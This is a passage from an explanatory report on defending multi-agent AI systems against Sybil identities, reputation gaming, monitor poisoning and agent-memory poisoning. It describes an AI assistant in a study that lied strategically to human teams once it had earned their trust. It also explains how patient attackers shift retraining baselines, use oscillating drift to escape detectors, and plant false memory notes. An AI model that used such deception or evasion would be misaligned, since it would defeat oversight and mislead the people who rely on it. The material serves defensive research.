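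SybilGuard uses random routes to exploit the bottleneck. For each incoming link, every user picks at random, once, the outgoing link that routes will follow. Two routes that enter an honest user by the same link therefore leave by the same link and stay together. An honest user accepts a newcomer if their routes cross. Sybils can send thousands of routes, but those that enter the honest region through the same link merge, which limits how many Sybils can be accepted.

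In a network of *n* honest users, the number of sybils accepted per attack link grows roughly with √n × log n. SybilLimit, a successor that uses many routes per user instead of one, brings this down to log n. For a million honest users, the difference is large:

| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Sybils accepted per attack link | about 2,000 | about 10 |
| Sybils accepted with ten attack links | about 20,000 | about 100 |
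| Attack links at which the guarantee ends | about 15,000 | about 100,000 |

Both methods also need random routes to reach every region of the network quickly. But real networks often contain tight communities with few links to the rest, and an honest community like this can look much like a cluster of sybils.

The more serious assumption is that honest links are hard to get. In SybilGuard and SybilLimit, the attacker must win a person's trust for each link, but people in some real social networks freely accept requests from strangers. EigenTrust and maximum flow give more weight to links with a record of good dealings, so gaining a link takes as much effort as providing good service. That may be very little, and Yu et al. (2008) point out in the journal version of *SybilGuard* that sybils can behave well at first and attack later.

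### When the identities are AI agents

The number of AI agent identities is almost no guide to the number of people behind them. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had over 1.5 million registered agents in early 2026 but only about 17,000 identifiable human principals, the people on whose behalf the agents act. That is an average of 88 agents per person, though a few people may have run most of them. The lower figure comes from the security firm Wiz, which found the site's database exposed. A company might run hundreds of agents for good reasons, but running many agents becomes an attack when they pass for independent participants.

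Punishment also becomes much less effective. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, proposes rules for AI agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base, and notes that banning an identity has little social consequence. An agent without memory may not register the punishment, so the system itself has to block the agent. The rules give newcomers the lowest weight and no right to review until they have a track record. Johnson computes trust with EigenTrust, starting from seeds that an administrator endorses.

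One detail of that design could again let an attacker gain trust by adding identities. In the original EigenTrust, an agent with no good dealings passes its trust to the seeds. In Johnson's version, it spreads its trust evenly over all agents, so each sybil gets some trust from every inactive agent. Johnson simulated 100 agents and left a full analysis of attacks to later work, so the simulations don't show how much this matters.

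In *Fortytwo*, Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025) require new AI nodes to pass test tasks in the fields they claim to know, such as mathematics or programming, so each new identity takes computation to create. But Douceur's argument still applies. An attacker can qualify one identity after another on the same hardware, and an attacker with cheap computing power pays less per identity than an honest newcomer. Entry tests therefore make sybils more expensive but don't cap their number. They also select for competence, which the supplier's agents may well have.

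How easily an attacker can get links matters more than how easily it can create identities. The bound of ten sybils per link is useful only if links are hard to get, and AI agents could endorse one another thousands of times a day. If an agent vouches for any counterpart after one smooth exchange, links become almost as easy to get as accounts. A company can influence this directly by deciding what its agents must have seen before they endorse anyone.

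### Anduin and the price of a false reputation

A payment creates a link that costs money to fake. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds a rating system from the records of x402, a protocol AI agents use to pay for online services. The records cover 66 million payments made over 157 days in 2026, worth $6.1 million in total, with a median of one cent. Existing ratings in such markets are easy to fake. The paper cites a study in which it cost $0.0027 to manipulate the median reputation.

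Anduin rates a new provider for a particular buyer by following payments in three steps:

1. It starts with the providers that the buyer already pays.
2. It finds other buyers who pay those same providers.
3. It checks which new providers those other buyers pay, and how much.

Suppose the company already pays a translation service, and a supplier wants the company's agent to discover a new service that the supplier runs. The supplier can create false buyers, whose payments to the new service cost it only the transaction fees because it receives the money itself. But the false buyers also have to pay the translation service, and the supplier doesn't get that money back. Every route from the company to the new service includes such a payment, so the new service's rating can't exceed the total that the false buyers spent at honest providers. If they spent $100 there, the rating is at most $100,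 whether the supplier used one false buyer or a thousand.

Ramji and colleagues compared this with collaborative filtering, the standard similarity rule. It counts how many buyers with overlapping purchases have paid the new provider. Under that rule, a false buyer counts as much as a real one after two tiny payments. The researchers then calculated the minimum a simulated attacker would have to spend.

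| Attacker's goal | Similarity rule | Anduin | Anduin cost as a share of those buyers' spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place for all 813 buyers tested | $358 | $8,259 | 20% |
| A place in the top ten for all 813 | $100 | $1,145 | 2.8% |
| First place for the 79 largest buyers | $53 | $5,490 | 14.6% |
| First place for the single largest buyer | $1.86 | $291 | 2.3% |

Under Anduin, manipulation is about 23 times as expensive as under the similarity rule when the attacker wants first place everywhere, and about 11 times as expensive when the top ten is enough. The protection reduced accuracy only slightly. In the version used for these calculations, Anduin gave first place to the provider that a buyer chose next in 22.8% of cases, compared with 23.2% for the similarity rule.

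The 20% figure is the most favourable in the table, and a low-and-slow attacker is more likely to have the other goals. A supplier that wants one large customer must spend $291 to come first in a list used by a buyer that spent $12,612 in 90 days. The attacker also receives the services it pays for, so it loses less than these amounts if it can use or resell them.

The proof assumes that no honest buyer has ever paid the attacker's provider and that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already uses, so it doesn't cover a provider that earns real customers before it turns on them. The evidence on accuracy is also limited, because only 813 of 136,646 buyers had made the kind of later purchase needed for the test, and predicting what a buyer will choose doesn't show that the choice was good. All four researchers did the work at Circle, the company behind the digital dollar used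 for most x402 payments.

Anduin can't help a buyer with no payment history, and it doesn't rate a new provider until another buyer in the network has paid that provider. A version that counted the days on which a buyer paid, instead of the dollars, predicted choices slightly better, at 25.5%. That version would force an attacker to wait as well as pay, though Ramji and colleagues didn't estimate how much the waiting would add to the attacker's costs.

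### Identity checks, deposits and proof of personhood

If a network can't make sybils useless, it can make identities scarce, but this takes away some privacy or puts honest newcomers at some disadvantage. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) describes a trade-off between making a system work for many purposes, running it without a trusted party, and resisting sybils.

**Identity checks** come closest to Douceur's trusted authority. A firm that must show its registration papers before its agents may vote can't easily appear as a hundred firms, though it may own subsidiaries or pay others to speak for it. The checks also create a record of who said what, which could discourage a small buyer from criticising a powerful supplier. For a similar reason, Kamvar and colleagues made anonymity a design goal and attached reputation to a pseudonym instead of a real-world identity.

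Privacy measures can also weaken unrecognised safeguards. Douceur gives the example of a storage system that derived identities partly from internet addresses, and so relied on the bodies that allocate them. A proposed privacy feature would have let users change their addresses, which would have removed most of the system's protection against sybils.

**Deposits** work even if agents are anonymous, but they deter only attackers who expect to be caught. Suppose a marketplace requires a refundable $100 per agent. At 5% annual interest, running 1,000 sybils for ten weeks costs the supplier about $960 if nobody detects them and the deposits are returned. The supplier needs $100,000 up front, which keeps out poorer attackers but also poorer honest firms. A non-refundable $100 fee would cost the full $100,000 whether or not anyone notices the attack. Loiseau notes that an entry fee also stops members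 from cheating and returning under a new name. For agents that make one-cent payments, either the deposit or the fee could exceed everything they will ever spend.

**Proof of personhood** ties an account to a distinct living person, ideally without revealing which one. Moltbook could apply it by giving each person one vote to share among all their agents, which would reduce 1.5 million votes to about 17,000. People could still rent out their credentials, and those who can't or won't enrol would lose their vote. Ramji and colleagues add that such a credential certifies who someone is, not whether their service is good, and that standards made for humans transfer poorly to software.

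The choice is easier for a company than for an open marketplace. The company issues the identities of its own ten agents, so it is already the trusted authority that Douceur's argument requires. It is exposed through the outsiders it listens to, such as reviewers, references and rented agents. It can accept information from all of them but give votes only to firms it has verified, with one vote per firm no matter how many agents the firm sends. A supplier could still flood the team with anonymous praise, so the agents would have to treat repeated claims from unverified sources as a single claim.

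## What does patience gain when trust, memory and alarms adapt?

Many systems weight agents by their past behaviour, retrain their alarms on recent traffic and save notes for later tasks. Because all three learn from behaviour, a patient attacker can shift these defences by behaving in a chosen way for long enough. The attacker's gain depends on how quickly the defences learn and whether any part of them stays fixed.

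### How a record becomes trust

The beta reputation score, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed in 2002, estimates how likely an agent's next act is to be good:

*score = (good acts + 1) / (all acts + 2)*

Adding 1 to the number of good acts and 2 to the number of all acts gives a newcomer a score of 1/2, or 0.5. An agent with 98 good acts and no bad ones scores 99/100, or 0.99. If it then commits ten bad acts in a row, it still scores 99/110, or 0.90. It would have to commit 98 bad acts in total before its score fell to that of a newcomer.

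A forgetting factor makes the score react faster by shrinking old evidence. With a factor of 0.9, the counts of good and bad acts each lose 10% before every new act, so a record never counts for more than ten acts.

| Record | All acts count equally | Forgetting factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 98 good acts | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Then 10 bad acts | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Then 10 more good acts | 0.91 | 0.73 |
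| A newcomer with 10 good acts | 0.92 | 0.88 |

When a trust score gives less weight to older acts, it falls quickly after a betrayal but also recovers quickly. An attacker whose score has dropped to 0.37 can do even better by returning under a new name, which starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.88 after ten good acts. The penalty therefore works only where new identities are hard to get.

Forgetting also limits an attacker who cheats at a low, steady rate. Suppose the company listens only to agents that score at least 0.8. Without forgetting, an agent with a long record can cheat in one act out of five indefinitely. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, it can cheat in only one out of 12, because its score dips after each bad act. An honest agent that makes random mistakes in 10% of its acts would average 0.83, so the same dips would often take it below 0.8.

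These figures assume that somebody can tell good acts from bad ones. If a rented agent scores 20 suppliers a week and inflates one score by 4 points, the company will probably count all 20 scores as good. Even if the company caught the inflated score every week, the agent's reputation, calculated with forgetting, would never drop below 0.82. The formula also gives every act the same weight, although one of the 20 scores may decide a large contract. Weighting acts by their stakes would make it harder for an agent to build trust on trivial tasks and then abuse it on an important one.

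### Choosing when to betray

An attacker who has earned trust must decide when to use it. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 25 teams of three students played 25 rounds of a trivia game with an AI assistant. In each round the players answered alone, saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question and divided influence points among themselves and the assistant. The team's score was the number of points it had given to whoever was right.

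For the first ten rounds the assistant was honest and 75% accurate. After that it tried to lower the team's score. It used a model of the players' trust to predict how much influence it would later lose by lying, and lied when the damage to the score seemed worth that loss. When it lied, it sided with the player who had been most accurate so far, provided that player was wrong in that round, so the lie had the support of the person the team had most reason to believe.

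Musaffar and colleagues tried two models of trust. One counted right and wrong answers, much as the beta score does, and the other was a small neural network trained on earlier games. Attacks based on either model harmed the teams, and the one based on the neural network posed the greater risk. The network also predicted more accurately how players would allocate points, which suggests that people don't simply count right and wrong answers. Players reduced the points they gave the assistant's answers as its mistakes accumulated, but too slowly to prevent the harm.

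All 25 teams faced an attack after round ten, so tiredness or harder questions could explain part of the drop. The game also showed players the right answer after every round, an advantage the supplier-scoring team lacks. An attacker whose lies nobody checks would lose trust more slowly.

The attack on xz Utils, a compression program included in most Linux systems, took more than two years. In late 2021 an account named Jia Tan began sending useful fixes to the project's only maintainer, a volunteer. During 2022 several other accounts with little history complained about slow progress and pressed the maintainer to share control. Many investigators believe that the same party ran all of these accounts. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and, in February 2024, released a version with a hidden back door that could have given the attacker control over many computers that accept remote logins.

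Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the back door a month later while investigating why logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux. A reputation score would not have helped, with or without forgetting, because Jia Tan had a long record of good work and needed only one bad release. Freund found the attack by measuring a side effect, which the account's reputation did not influence.

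### Checking the current answer as well as the record

A reputation system can guard against sudden betrayal by letting evidence about the current task override an agent's record. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, built such a system for teams in which every agent answers the same question. Suppose three agents with excellent records give the same wrong answer to a geometry problem, and seven agents with weaker records give the right one. A vote weighted only by reputation may choose the wrong answer. MiniRep adds several checks before it combines the answers:

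1. It estimates the quality of each answer from its agreement with the other answers and from the judgement of a small language model. A second, smaller model looks for signs of manipulation, such as a false claim that everyone agrees.
2. It raises or lowers each agent's historical weight according to these estimates. An answer flagged as malicious loses over 99% of its weight.
3. It caps the combined weight of agents that run on the same language model. Three such agents with equal weights together get at most 1.11 times the weight of one.
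4. It selects seven of the ten agents and combines their answers.
5. It then updates the agents' records for the next task. A flagged agent stays under restriction for at least three tasks.

The records fall faster than they rise. If an agent's answers have scored 0.9 for quality and one scores 0.1, its recent average drops to 0.66. It then takes 19 answers scoring 0.9 to bring the average back to 0.85. The recent average is only one part of an agent's weight, but it recovers more slowly after a bad answer than it would with a plain forgetting factor.

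Zhang and colleagues tested seven attacks, each with three malicious agents in a team of ten. In three attacks, the agents coordinated wrong answers within a task by giving the same random answer, searching for the most damaging one, or reaching one wrong conclusion through different arguments. In two others, they behaved well for 30 tasks and then attacked, either with all of them active on every task or with only some of them active. The last two attacks made one small change to an honest answer, altering either an arithmetic operation or a boundary value.

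The tests used 100 tasks each from collections of competition mathematics (MATH), programming and emotion labelling in text. The 112 attack conditions per collection covered four mixes of stronger and weaker models and four choices of which agents were malicious. The table shows average accuracy for mathematics and programming.

| Method | Mathematics, no attack | Mathematics, attacked | Programming, no attack | Programming, attacked |
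|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 59.25% | 43.75% | 79.50% | 51.75% |
| Beta reputation | 55.25% | 54.37% | 76.75% | 73.87% |
| EigenTrust, adapted | 56.00% | 42.01% | 76.50% | 77.92% |
| MiniRep | 66.75% | 61.95% | 77.75% | 78.15% |

Under attack, MiniRep scored 61.95% on mathematics, compared with 54.37% for the best alternative, beta reputation. But it also led the best alternative by 7.5 points without attacks. The attacks lowered MiniRep's score by 4.8 points on average and beta reputation's by only 0.9. Most of MiniRep's lead therefore comes from judging answers better in general. In programming it barely beat EigenTrust, and results on emotion labels were mixed. In teams made up only of weaker models, its lead in mathematics disappeared.

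The system was also better at recognising poor answers than at identifying attackers. In mathematics, its detector flagged about 35% of malicious answers and 9% of the others. In programming, it flagged only about 10% of the malicious ones. The small language model gave low marks to 98% of malicious answers in mathematics and 45% of the others, though many of those were wrong. These checks also worked on the two attacks that made small changes, which Zhang and colleagues had left out of the checking models' training data. MiniRep scored 61% and 62% in mathematics under those attacks.

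The design assumes that agents keep the same identity across tasks and that the system knows which of them share a language model. An attacker who registered three copies of one model under different descriptions would escape the cap. In the tests, the agents exchanged no messages before the vote, and no attacker tried to fool the checking models directly. The patient attackers attacked on every task after the first 30, or with a chosen subset of the malicious agents, so the results are weak evidence of how the design would handle an attacker that lies once in 50 tasks. Supplier scores would also be harder to check than mathematics, because a score of 74 instead of 70 isn't clearly wrong.

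### Trust borrowed from another skill

An agent that is good at one task may be bad at another, so a separate reputation for each skill should be more accurate than a single score. Xia and Wang (2026) tested this in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, using published results from 14 AI agents on tasks in seven apps. Choosing the best agent for each app gave an average score of 0.784, compared with 0.743 for always choosing the best agent overall.

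An agent may have little or no record in a given skill. A platform can fill the gap with evidence from related skills, at a reduced weight. Xia and Wang gave each result in a related skill a tenth of the weight of a direct result, then took the weighted average. An attacker can exploit this by succeeding at an easy related skill and never attempting the skill it wants to be chosen for.

In the example, the attacker has a perfect record in note-taking and no record with the phone app. Its estimated phone skill is (0.1 × 24 × 1) / (0.1 × 24) = 1 after 24 successes in note-taking, and (0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1) = 1 after only one. The number of successes and the reduced weight of 0.1 both cancel out, so a single success lets the attacker outrank every honest agent. The platform then sends phone tasks to an agent that can't do them. The gap in real ability between the best agent and the chosen one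 rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Limiting how many easy tasks count doesn't help, since one easy task is enough. Xia and Wang also tried allowing borrowing only between skills that go together, but this failed because note-taking and phone skills were strongly correlated among the honest agents. A rule that gives an agent no borrowed credit in a skill until it has at least one direct result there brought the gap back to 0. An attacker could get round this rule by deliberately failing one phone task and then outweighing the failure with 64 note-taking successes. After two failed phone tasks, 64 successes were not enough.

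The starting values in the beta score would be another partial remedy, though Xia and Wang did not test them as a defence. With the added 1 and 2, one borrowed success would give a phone score of 0.52 and 24 would give 0.77, so the attacker would again have to build a record. Both remedies make it harder for honest newcomers to get their first tasks, and neither stops an agent that is good with phones and behaves well until an important task comes along. Xia and Wang also added their attackers to existing records and did not run them against a working platform.

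### Alarms that retrain on live traffic

Alarms need a baseline, and many monitors keep updating theirs because normal behaviour changes. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when the supplier's average score is more than 3 points above a baseline that starts at 70. After every week without an alarm, the monitor moves the baseline a tenth of the way towards the latest score.

An attacker who can steer the team's average starts with a score of 73, which moves the baseline to 70.3. The attacker can then raise the score to 73.3 the next week and to 74.2 by the fifth, which puts the supplier ahead of its rival, which scores 74. After a year, the baseline would have risen by almost 16 points. If the baseline had stayed at 70, the attacker could never have raised the score above 73.

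Security researchers call this a boiling frog attack, after the fable of a frog that doesn't notice the water slowly heating up. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied it in a detector for large computer networks. The detector learned how traffic on different links normally rises and falls together, and flagged traffic that didn't fit the pattern. An attacker who planned to flood one route could send extra traffic along it in advance, so the detector would classify large swings there as normal.

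In early tests by Rubinstein and colleagues, the detector missed 4% of attacks when it had learned from clean data. It missed 24% when the attacker had added an average of 10% more traffic to the affected links. An attacker who increased the traffic by only 5% each week had a 50% chance of going undetected after three weeks of retraining. Rubinstein and colleagues also built a detector that limits how much unusual measurements can change the pattern it learns, and poisoning had much less effect on it.

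Marius Kloft and Pavel Laskov later proved how quickly such an attacker can progress. Their detector uses the average of past traffic as its centre and flags anything further from it than a fixed radius. The attacker's best strategy is to place every item just inside the edge, in the direction it wants the centre to move. The table applies their formulas to a detector that starts with 1,000 harmless items and then receives traffic only from the attacker.

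| Distance the centre moves | Items needed if the detector keeps all its history | Items needed if each new item replaces an average old one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 |

When the history is long, each new item has less influence on the average, so each further step takes an attacker much more effort. A long history also makes the detector slow to adjust to legitimate changes, such as a new language model that scores all suppliers a little higher.

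The attacker is far weaker when harmless traffic keeps arriving, because harmless items pull the centre back. If the attacker controls a share *s* of the traffic, the centre's expected movement can never exceed *s*/(1 − *s*) radii, however long the attack lasts. This limit is 0.11 radii with 10% of the traffic and one radius with half of it. The movement also causes harmless items on the far side to trigger alarms, which can reveal the attack. Kloft and Laskov showed that stopping the updates when false alarms rise above a set level limits the attacker further.

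For the scoring team, the choice of baseline therefore matters as much as the speed of learning. If each supplier had a separate baseline, most of the data for it could come from that supplier's own documents. A supplier that provided 90% of the data could move the centre by up to nine radii. If the company instead learned one baseline for the changes in all its suppliers' scores, and had 50 suppliers with equal amounts of data, each would control 2% of the data and could move the centre by only 0.02 radii.

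### Slow change against a fixed baseline

An attacker can't retrain a fixed baseline, but the baseline may still miss slow changes. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) studied this with four simulated walking robots. A model predicted each robot's next sensor readings, and detectors compared the prediction errors with those from 300 clean steps before the readings began to drift.

All three types of detector almost never raised an alarm below a certain rate of drift and almost always did above it. Training a more accurate prediction model hardly changed that rate, because the detector measured errors relative to their normal variation. The square-root law from detection theory suggests a more gradual change, with weaker drift taking longer to detect, but each run ended after 700 drifting steps, so any later detection could not be recorded.

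One of the robots, which hops on a single leg, often fell before the detector raised an alarm. At one moderate rate of drift, it fell after about 25 steps, while the detector needed about 50 steps of data. This robot was already fragile and fell in about half the runs with almost no drift. The result still matters for a team of agents that may sign a contract before its monitor has collected enough evidence.

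Hong also tried CUSUM, but it raised false alarms in over 95% of the cases that had no drift, because the prediction errors were unstable even in normal operation. A team of language models may be at least as unstable as these robots.

None of the detectors caught a drift that swung evenly up and down, at any strength tested. Hong argues that the errors cancel over each cycle. Size may also be part of the reason, because steady drift kept growing and by the end of a run was 700 times as large as the peak of an oscillation with the same nominal strength. But size can't explain everything, since on some robots the detectors caught steady drifts that stayed smaller than the strongest oscillation. An oscillation would not give the supplier a lasting rise in its score, but a supplier that knew when the company would choose could raise its score that week and let it fall in the others.

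### How false notes persist

An agent with long-term memory usually reads relevant notes before a task and saves new ones afterwards. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on this kind of memory, describes how one false observation can spread. The agent saves a note based on it, a later session retrieves that note, and that session's own notes may then build on it. The attacker doesn't have to tamper with the agent's instructions, its memory software or any later tool result.

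A few poisoned records can have a large influence on an agent because it reads only the records that match its current task. In the *MemoryGraft* (2025) experiments, a small number of poisoned records made up a large share of what agents retrieved for the relevant tasks. These records looked like examples of past successes and led agents to skip checks or reuse outdated results. They contained no openly harmful instruction, and their influence lasted until someone cleaned or rebuilt the memory.

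Agents can also distort notes without an attacker's help when they summarise their own summaries. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, give the example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. After several rewrites, the note says that the user loves very spicy food, and the agent recommends wings with one of the hottest peppers. An attacker can exploit this by supplying an accurate note, such as "two late deliveries, both during a strike". Without further action by the attacker, the agents' summaries could turn it into "late deliveries were not the supplier's fault" and finally "reliable supplier".

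It is difficult to find the harmful note after an attack. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes an agent that read five notes before booking a flight and then leaked the user's login details. Only neutralising the third note prevented the leak. Neither a note's wording nor its relevance to the task could reliably identify the cause, because a suspicious note may have no effect and a bland one may cause the harm. Removing notes one at a time and repeating the task is more reliable, but takes too long to do for every decision. It would also work poorly when many notes each have a small effect. If ten notes each add 0.4 points, removing one changes the score by less than the normal variation between runs.

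Filters for prompt injection cover only part of the problem, according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on agent memory. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) points out that telling a false statement from a true one generally requires evidence from outside the text.

### Provenance, expiry and a frozen copy

An agent that can't judge a note by its content can still record where the note came from, but that record helps only if the system uses it well. *Utility Under Attack* tested a memory that ranked notes by how well they matched the task and ranked those from untrusted sources lower. The results were statistically indistinguishable from having no defence (p = 0.80), and the researchers concluded that this kind of scoring had no usable setting.

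One proposed defence is to limit how many untrusted notes an agent reads, though its proposers haven't built such a system. If an agent reads ten notes and reserves eight places for trusted sources, a supplier who plants a hundred notes can fill only two. The limit would also keep out useful information when most of it comes from outside, as it does for a new supplier.

An agent can also lose track of where a note came from. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes attacks in which the agent summarises the note, a trusted tool repeats it, or false sources appear to confirm it. Up to 68% of these attacks succeeded against existing defences, which judged a note by its content or by the steps that had produced it. The paper instead proposes fixing a note's authority when the agent first saves it, based on where the information came from. Later summaries can't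 raise that authority, and confirmation counts only if it comes from sources that one party can't easily create in large numbers. No attack succeeded against this design on any of the eight models tested, and the agents remained just as useful for legitimate tasks.

That protection limits which notes may authorise an action, so it would stop a supplier's document from triggering a payment, for example. But a low-authority note can still lead a scoring agent to score slightly more generously, unless the company also keeps such notes out of the scoring.

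Expiry dates limit how long a false note can work, but less reliably if the clock restarts each time an agent uses the note. The framework by Lam and colleagues lowers a note's weight as the time since its last use grows. With a time scale of ten weeks and the simplest form of their formula, an unused note falls below half its weight after seven weeks. A note that an agent reads every week never falls below 90%, so a false note that agents keep using would outlast harmless notes that nobody needs. Measuring age from the day the agent saved the note would avoid this, but it would also discard old facts that are still true.

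The third protection is a reference copy that nobody can change. In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), researchers altered an agent's working notes at different points in tasks that it had otherwise completed. The agent often noticed a change made mid-task, when it could still compare the notes with its conversation, but it didn't notice one made right after it had written its plan. Once it had cleared the conversation, it never recovered from an altered fact, because the evidence against that fact was gone. These were observations of individual cases, so they don't give a detection rate.

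Lam and colleagues propose keeping all original observations in a permanent log and regularly correcting the working memory against it. If each rewrite adds at most a fixed error, the total error then depends on the time since the last correction, not the age of the memory. Suppose each weekly rewrite could inflate the supplier's score by up to 0.4 points. Without corrections, the error could reach 20.8 points after a year. With a correction every four weeks, it would stay within 1.6 points plus whatever the corrections failed to remove. The proposal includes no experiments, and the bound assumes that corrections work.

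Frozen starting scores would help in the same way when the agents discuss a supplier every week. In the earlier calculation for a fully connected team, agents that started each week from their last saved scores moved almost 90% of the way to the attacker's fixed score in six weeks. If they started from the same verified scores every week, they would never move more than 31% of the way, as in the first week. If the honest agents started at 70 and the attacker stayed at 74, the agents' score at the end of the sixth week would be 71.2 instead of about 73.6.

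A fixed reference also preserves any errors it had when the company created it. Lam and colleagues warn that a memory that rejects anything in conflict with established facts may also reject real changes, such as a user's new address. Similarly, a log of original observations keeps any false claims in the supplier's documents. Correcting the notes against that log removes distortions that the agents added later, but only independent evidence, such as the warehouse's own delivery records, can expose a claim that was false from the start.

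## Does watching the whole group reveal what watching each member misses?

Watching a whole group can expose manipulation that isn't visible in any single member's behaviour, because identities run by one party tend to act at the same time, on the same targets or through the same infrastructure. Banks and social networks have long looked for such patterns. The patterns are harder to interpret in an agent team because honest agents often run on the same model and read the same files, so they behave alike too.

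### How banks add up split deposits

A US bank must file a report when one person deposits more than $10,000 in cash in a business day, counting deposits at all its branches. Deposits of $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 in the afternoon therefore require a report. The bank adds together deposits by different people only if it knows they are acting for the same person.

The total resets each business day, so $6,000 on Monday and $5,000 on Tuesday require no cash report. Splitting transactions to avoid the report is a crime called structuring, and prosecutors don't have to show that the money came from a crime. A bank that suspects structuring must file a separate, confidential report, usually once the suspicious transactions total $5,000.

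The offence of structuring depends on the customer's purpose, which the total of their deposits can't show. A shop whose insurance covers only $10,000 in cash has an innocent reason to deposit $9,000 at a time. In 2017, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined a sample of structuring investigations and found that the money came from legal sources in about nine out of ten. Congress later restricted the tax authority's power to seize money in such cases.

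The company that scores suppliers could adopt both rules. It could add up all changes to a supplier's score across all ten agents over a fixed period. It could also forbid suppliers from presenting one party's claim as several independent opinions, which would make the hidden connection a violation even if every claim were true.

### Twenty accounts that look normal

Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 suppliers and 10,000 reviewer accounts, and each account posts ten reviews over 100 days. One supplier secretly runs 20 of the accounts. Each of the 20 reviews seven suppliers at random and uses its other three reviews to praise the supplier that runs it and two sister companies. No single account looks unusual, but all 20 praise the same company on the same day.

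Two accounts have a match each time they review the same supplier on the same day. If honest reviewers chose suppliers and days at random, a pair of accounts would have 0.001 matches on average. The marketplace has about 50 million pairs, so chance alone would produce about 50,000 pairs with one match and 20 pairs with two. The chance of finding a pair with three matches would be about 0.4%. The supplier's accounts form 190 pairs, and each pair has at least three matches.

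But real reviewers don't choose at random. Suppose three popular suppliers raise their prices on three different days, and every honest account has a 10% chance of reviewing each one on the day of its rise. About ten honest accounts would then review all three on those days without any contact. A detector built on the assumption of random choices would flag them too.

### Accounts that act in step

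Facebook faced this problem with bought Likes. Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013) built *CopyCatch* to find groups of many accounts that Like most of the same pages, with the Likes for each page falling within a short period that can differ from page to page. Checking every possible group would take far too long, so the program starts with a few accounts. It adjusts the pages and times to fit those accounts, then the accounts to fit the pages and times, and repeats until the group stops growing.

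Facebook ran CopyCatch on a network of over a billion users and billions of Likes. CopyCatch's settings determine what it can find. With a minimum of 20 accounts and three pages, and a period of one day, it could find the group in the example. It would miss a group of 19, or one that spread its reviews of each company over a month.

*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system that compares accounts in pairs. Two actions match if they happen at about the same time and have the same target or come from the same internet address. The similarity of two accounts is the number of matching actions divided by the number of distinct actions they performed. The system then groups accounts that remain similar over a sustained period.

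In one month, SynchroTrap found more than two million malicious accounts and 1,156 large campaigns on Facebook and Instagram. Over 99% of the flagged accounts in a checked sample were malicious. The number of malicious accounts it missed is unknown.

Harmless activity can dilute this measure. In the marketplace example, two of the supplier's accounts share three reviews out of 17 distinct ones, a similarity of 0.18. If each account posted 20 more harmless reviews, the similarity would fall to 0.05.

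### Dense blocks and camouflage

Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016) designed *FRAUDAR* to withstand this kind of dilution, which they call camouflage. FRAUDAR ignores timing. It draws a link between each account and each product that the account reviews, then looks for a block of accounts and products with unusually many links for its size:

*score = total weight of the links inside the block / number of accounts and products in the block*

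Links to popular products weigh less because many honest accounts review those products. The program starts with the whole network and repeatedly removes the account or product that contributes least to the total. It then keeps the highest-scoring block from this process.

Camouflage doesn't lower a fraudulent block's score. When fraudulent accounts also review honest products, they add links outside the block but don't change the links inside it, its size or the popularity of the promoted products. Using hijacked accounts with a long honest history doesn't lower the score either, for the same reason.

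FRAUDAR also guarantees that the block it finds scores at least half as high as the best block in the network. If its block scores 10, no block can score above 20. If every link counts as 1, an attacker with 1,000 accounts and 50 products could then have at most 21,000 links between them, out of a possible 50,000.

FRAUDAR's guarantee does little against a small group. The supplier's 20 accounts and three companies have 60 links between them, for an unweighted score of 2.6, compared with 9.1 for the whole marketplace. FRAUDAR would therefore miss this group, even though three shared dates are enough to detect it. In a Twitter network with 1.47 billion follower links, FRAUDAR did find a block of more than 4,000 accounts. Most of those accounts had posted tweets showing that they used services that sell followers.

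### How AI companies link accounts

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. According to Anthropic, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could easily reach.

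Anthropic linked the accounts through IP addresses, technical details of the requests and shared infrastructure, and in some cases other companies confirmed the link. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. In the same month, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from.

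Shared infrastructure can also link innocent people to a campaign. Anthropic described a network of over 20,000 accounts whose operators mixed the campaign's requests with those of unrelated customers, so an investigator who treated everyone behind the network as one party would accuse those customers too. Anthropic gave no false-positive rate for its methods. These campaigns also needed enormous volume, whereas a supplier could influence a scoring team with a handful of accounts that share no payment card or internet address.

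### Detectors that read the message graph

In an agent team, the links show which agents write to one another. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, built a detector that uses these links as well as the messages:

1. After each round of discussion, it converts each agent's messages into a list of numbers that represents their meaning.
2. A neural network combines each agent's list with the lists of the agents that wrote to it.
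3. The network, which has learned from conversations with labelled attackers, estimates how likely it is that each agent is compromised.
4. The system cuts the outgoing links of the agents it suspects, so their messages no longer reach the others.

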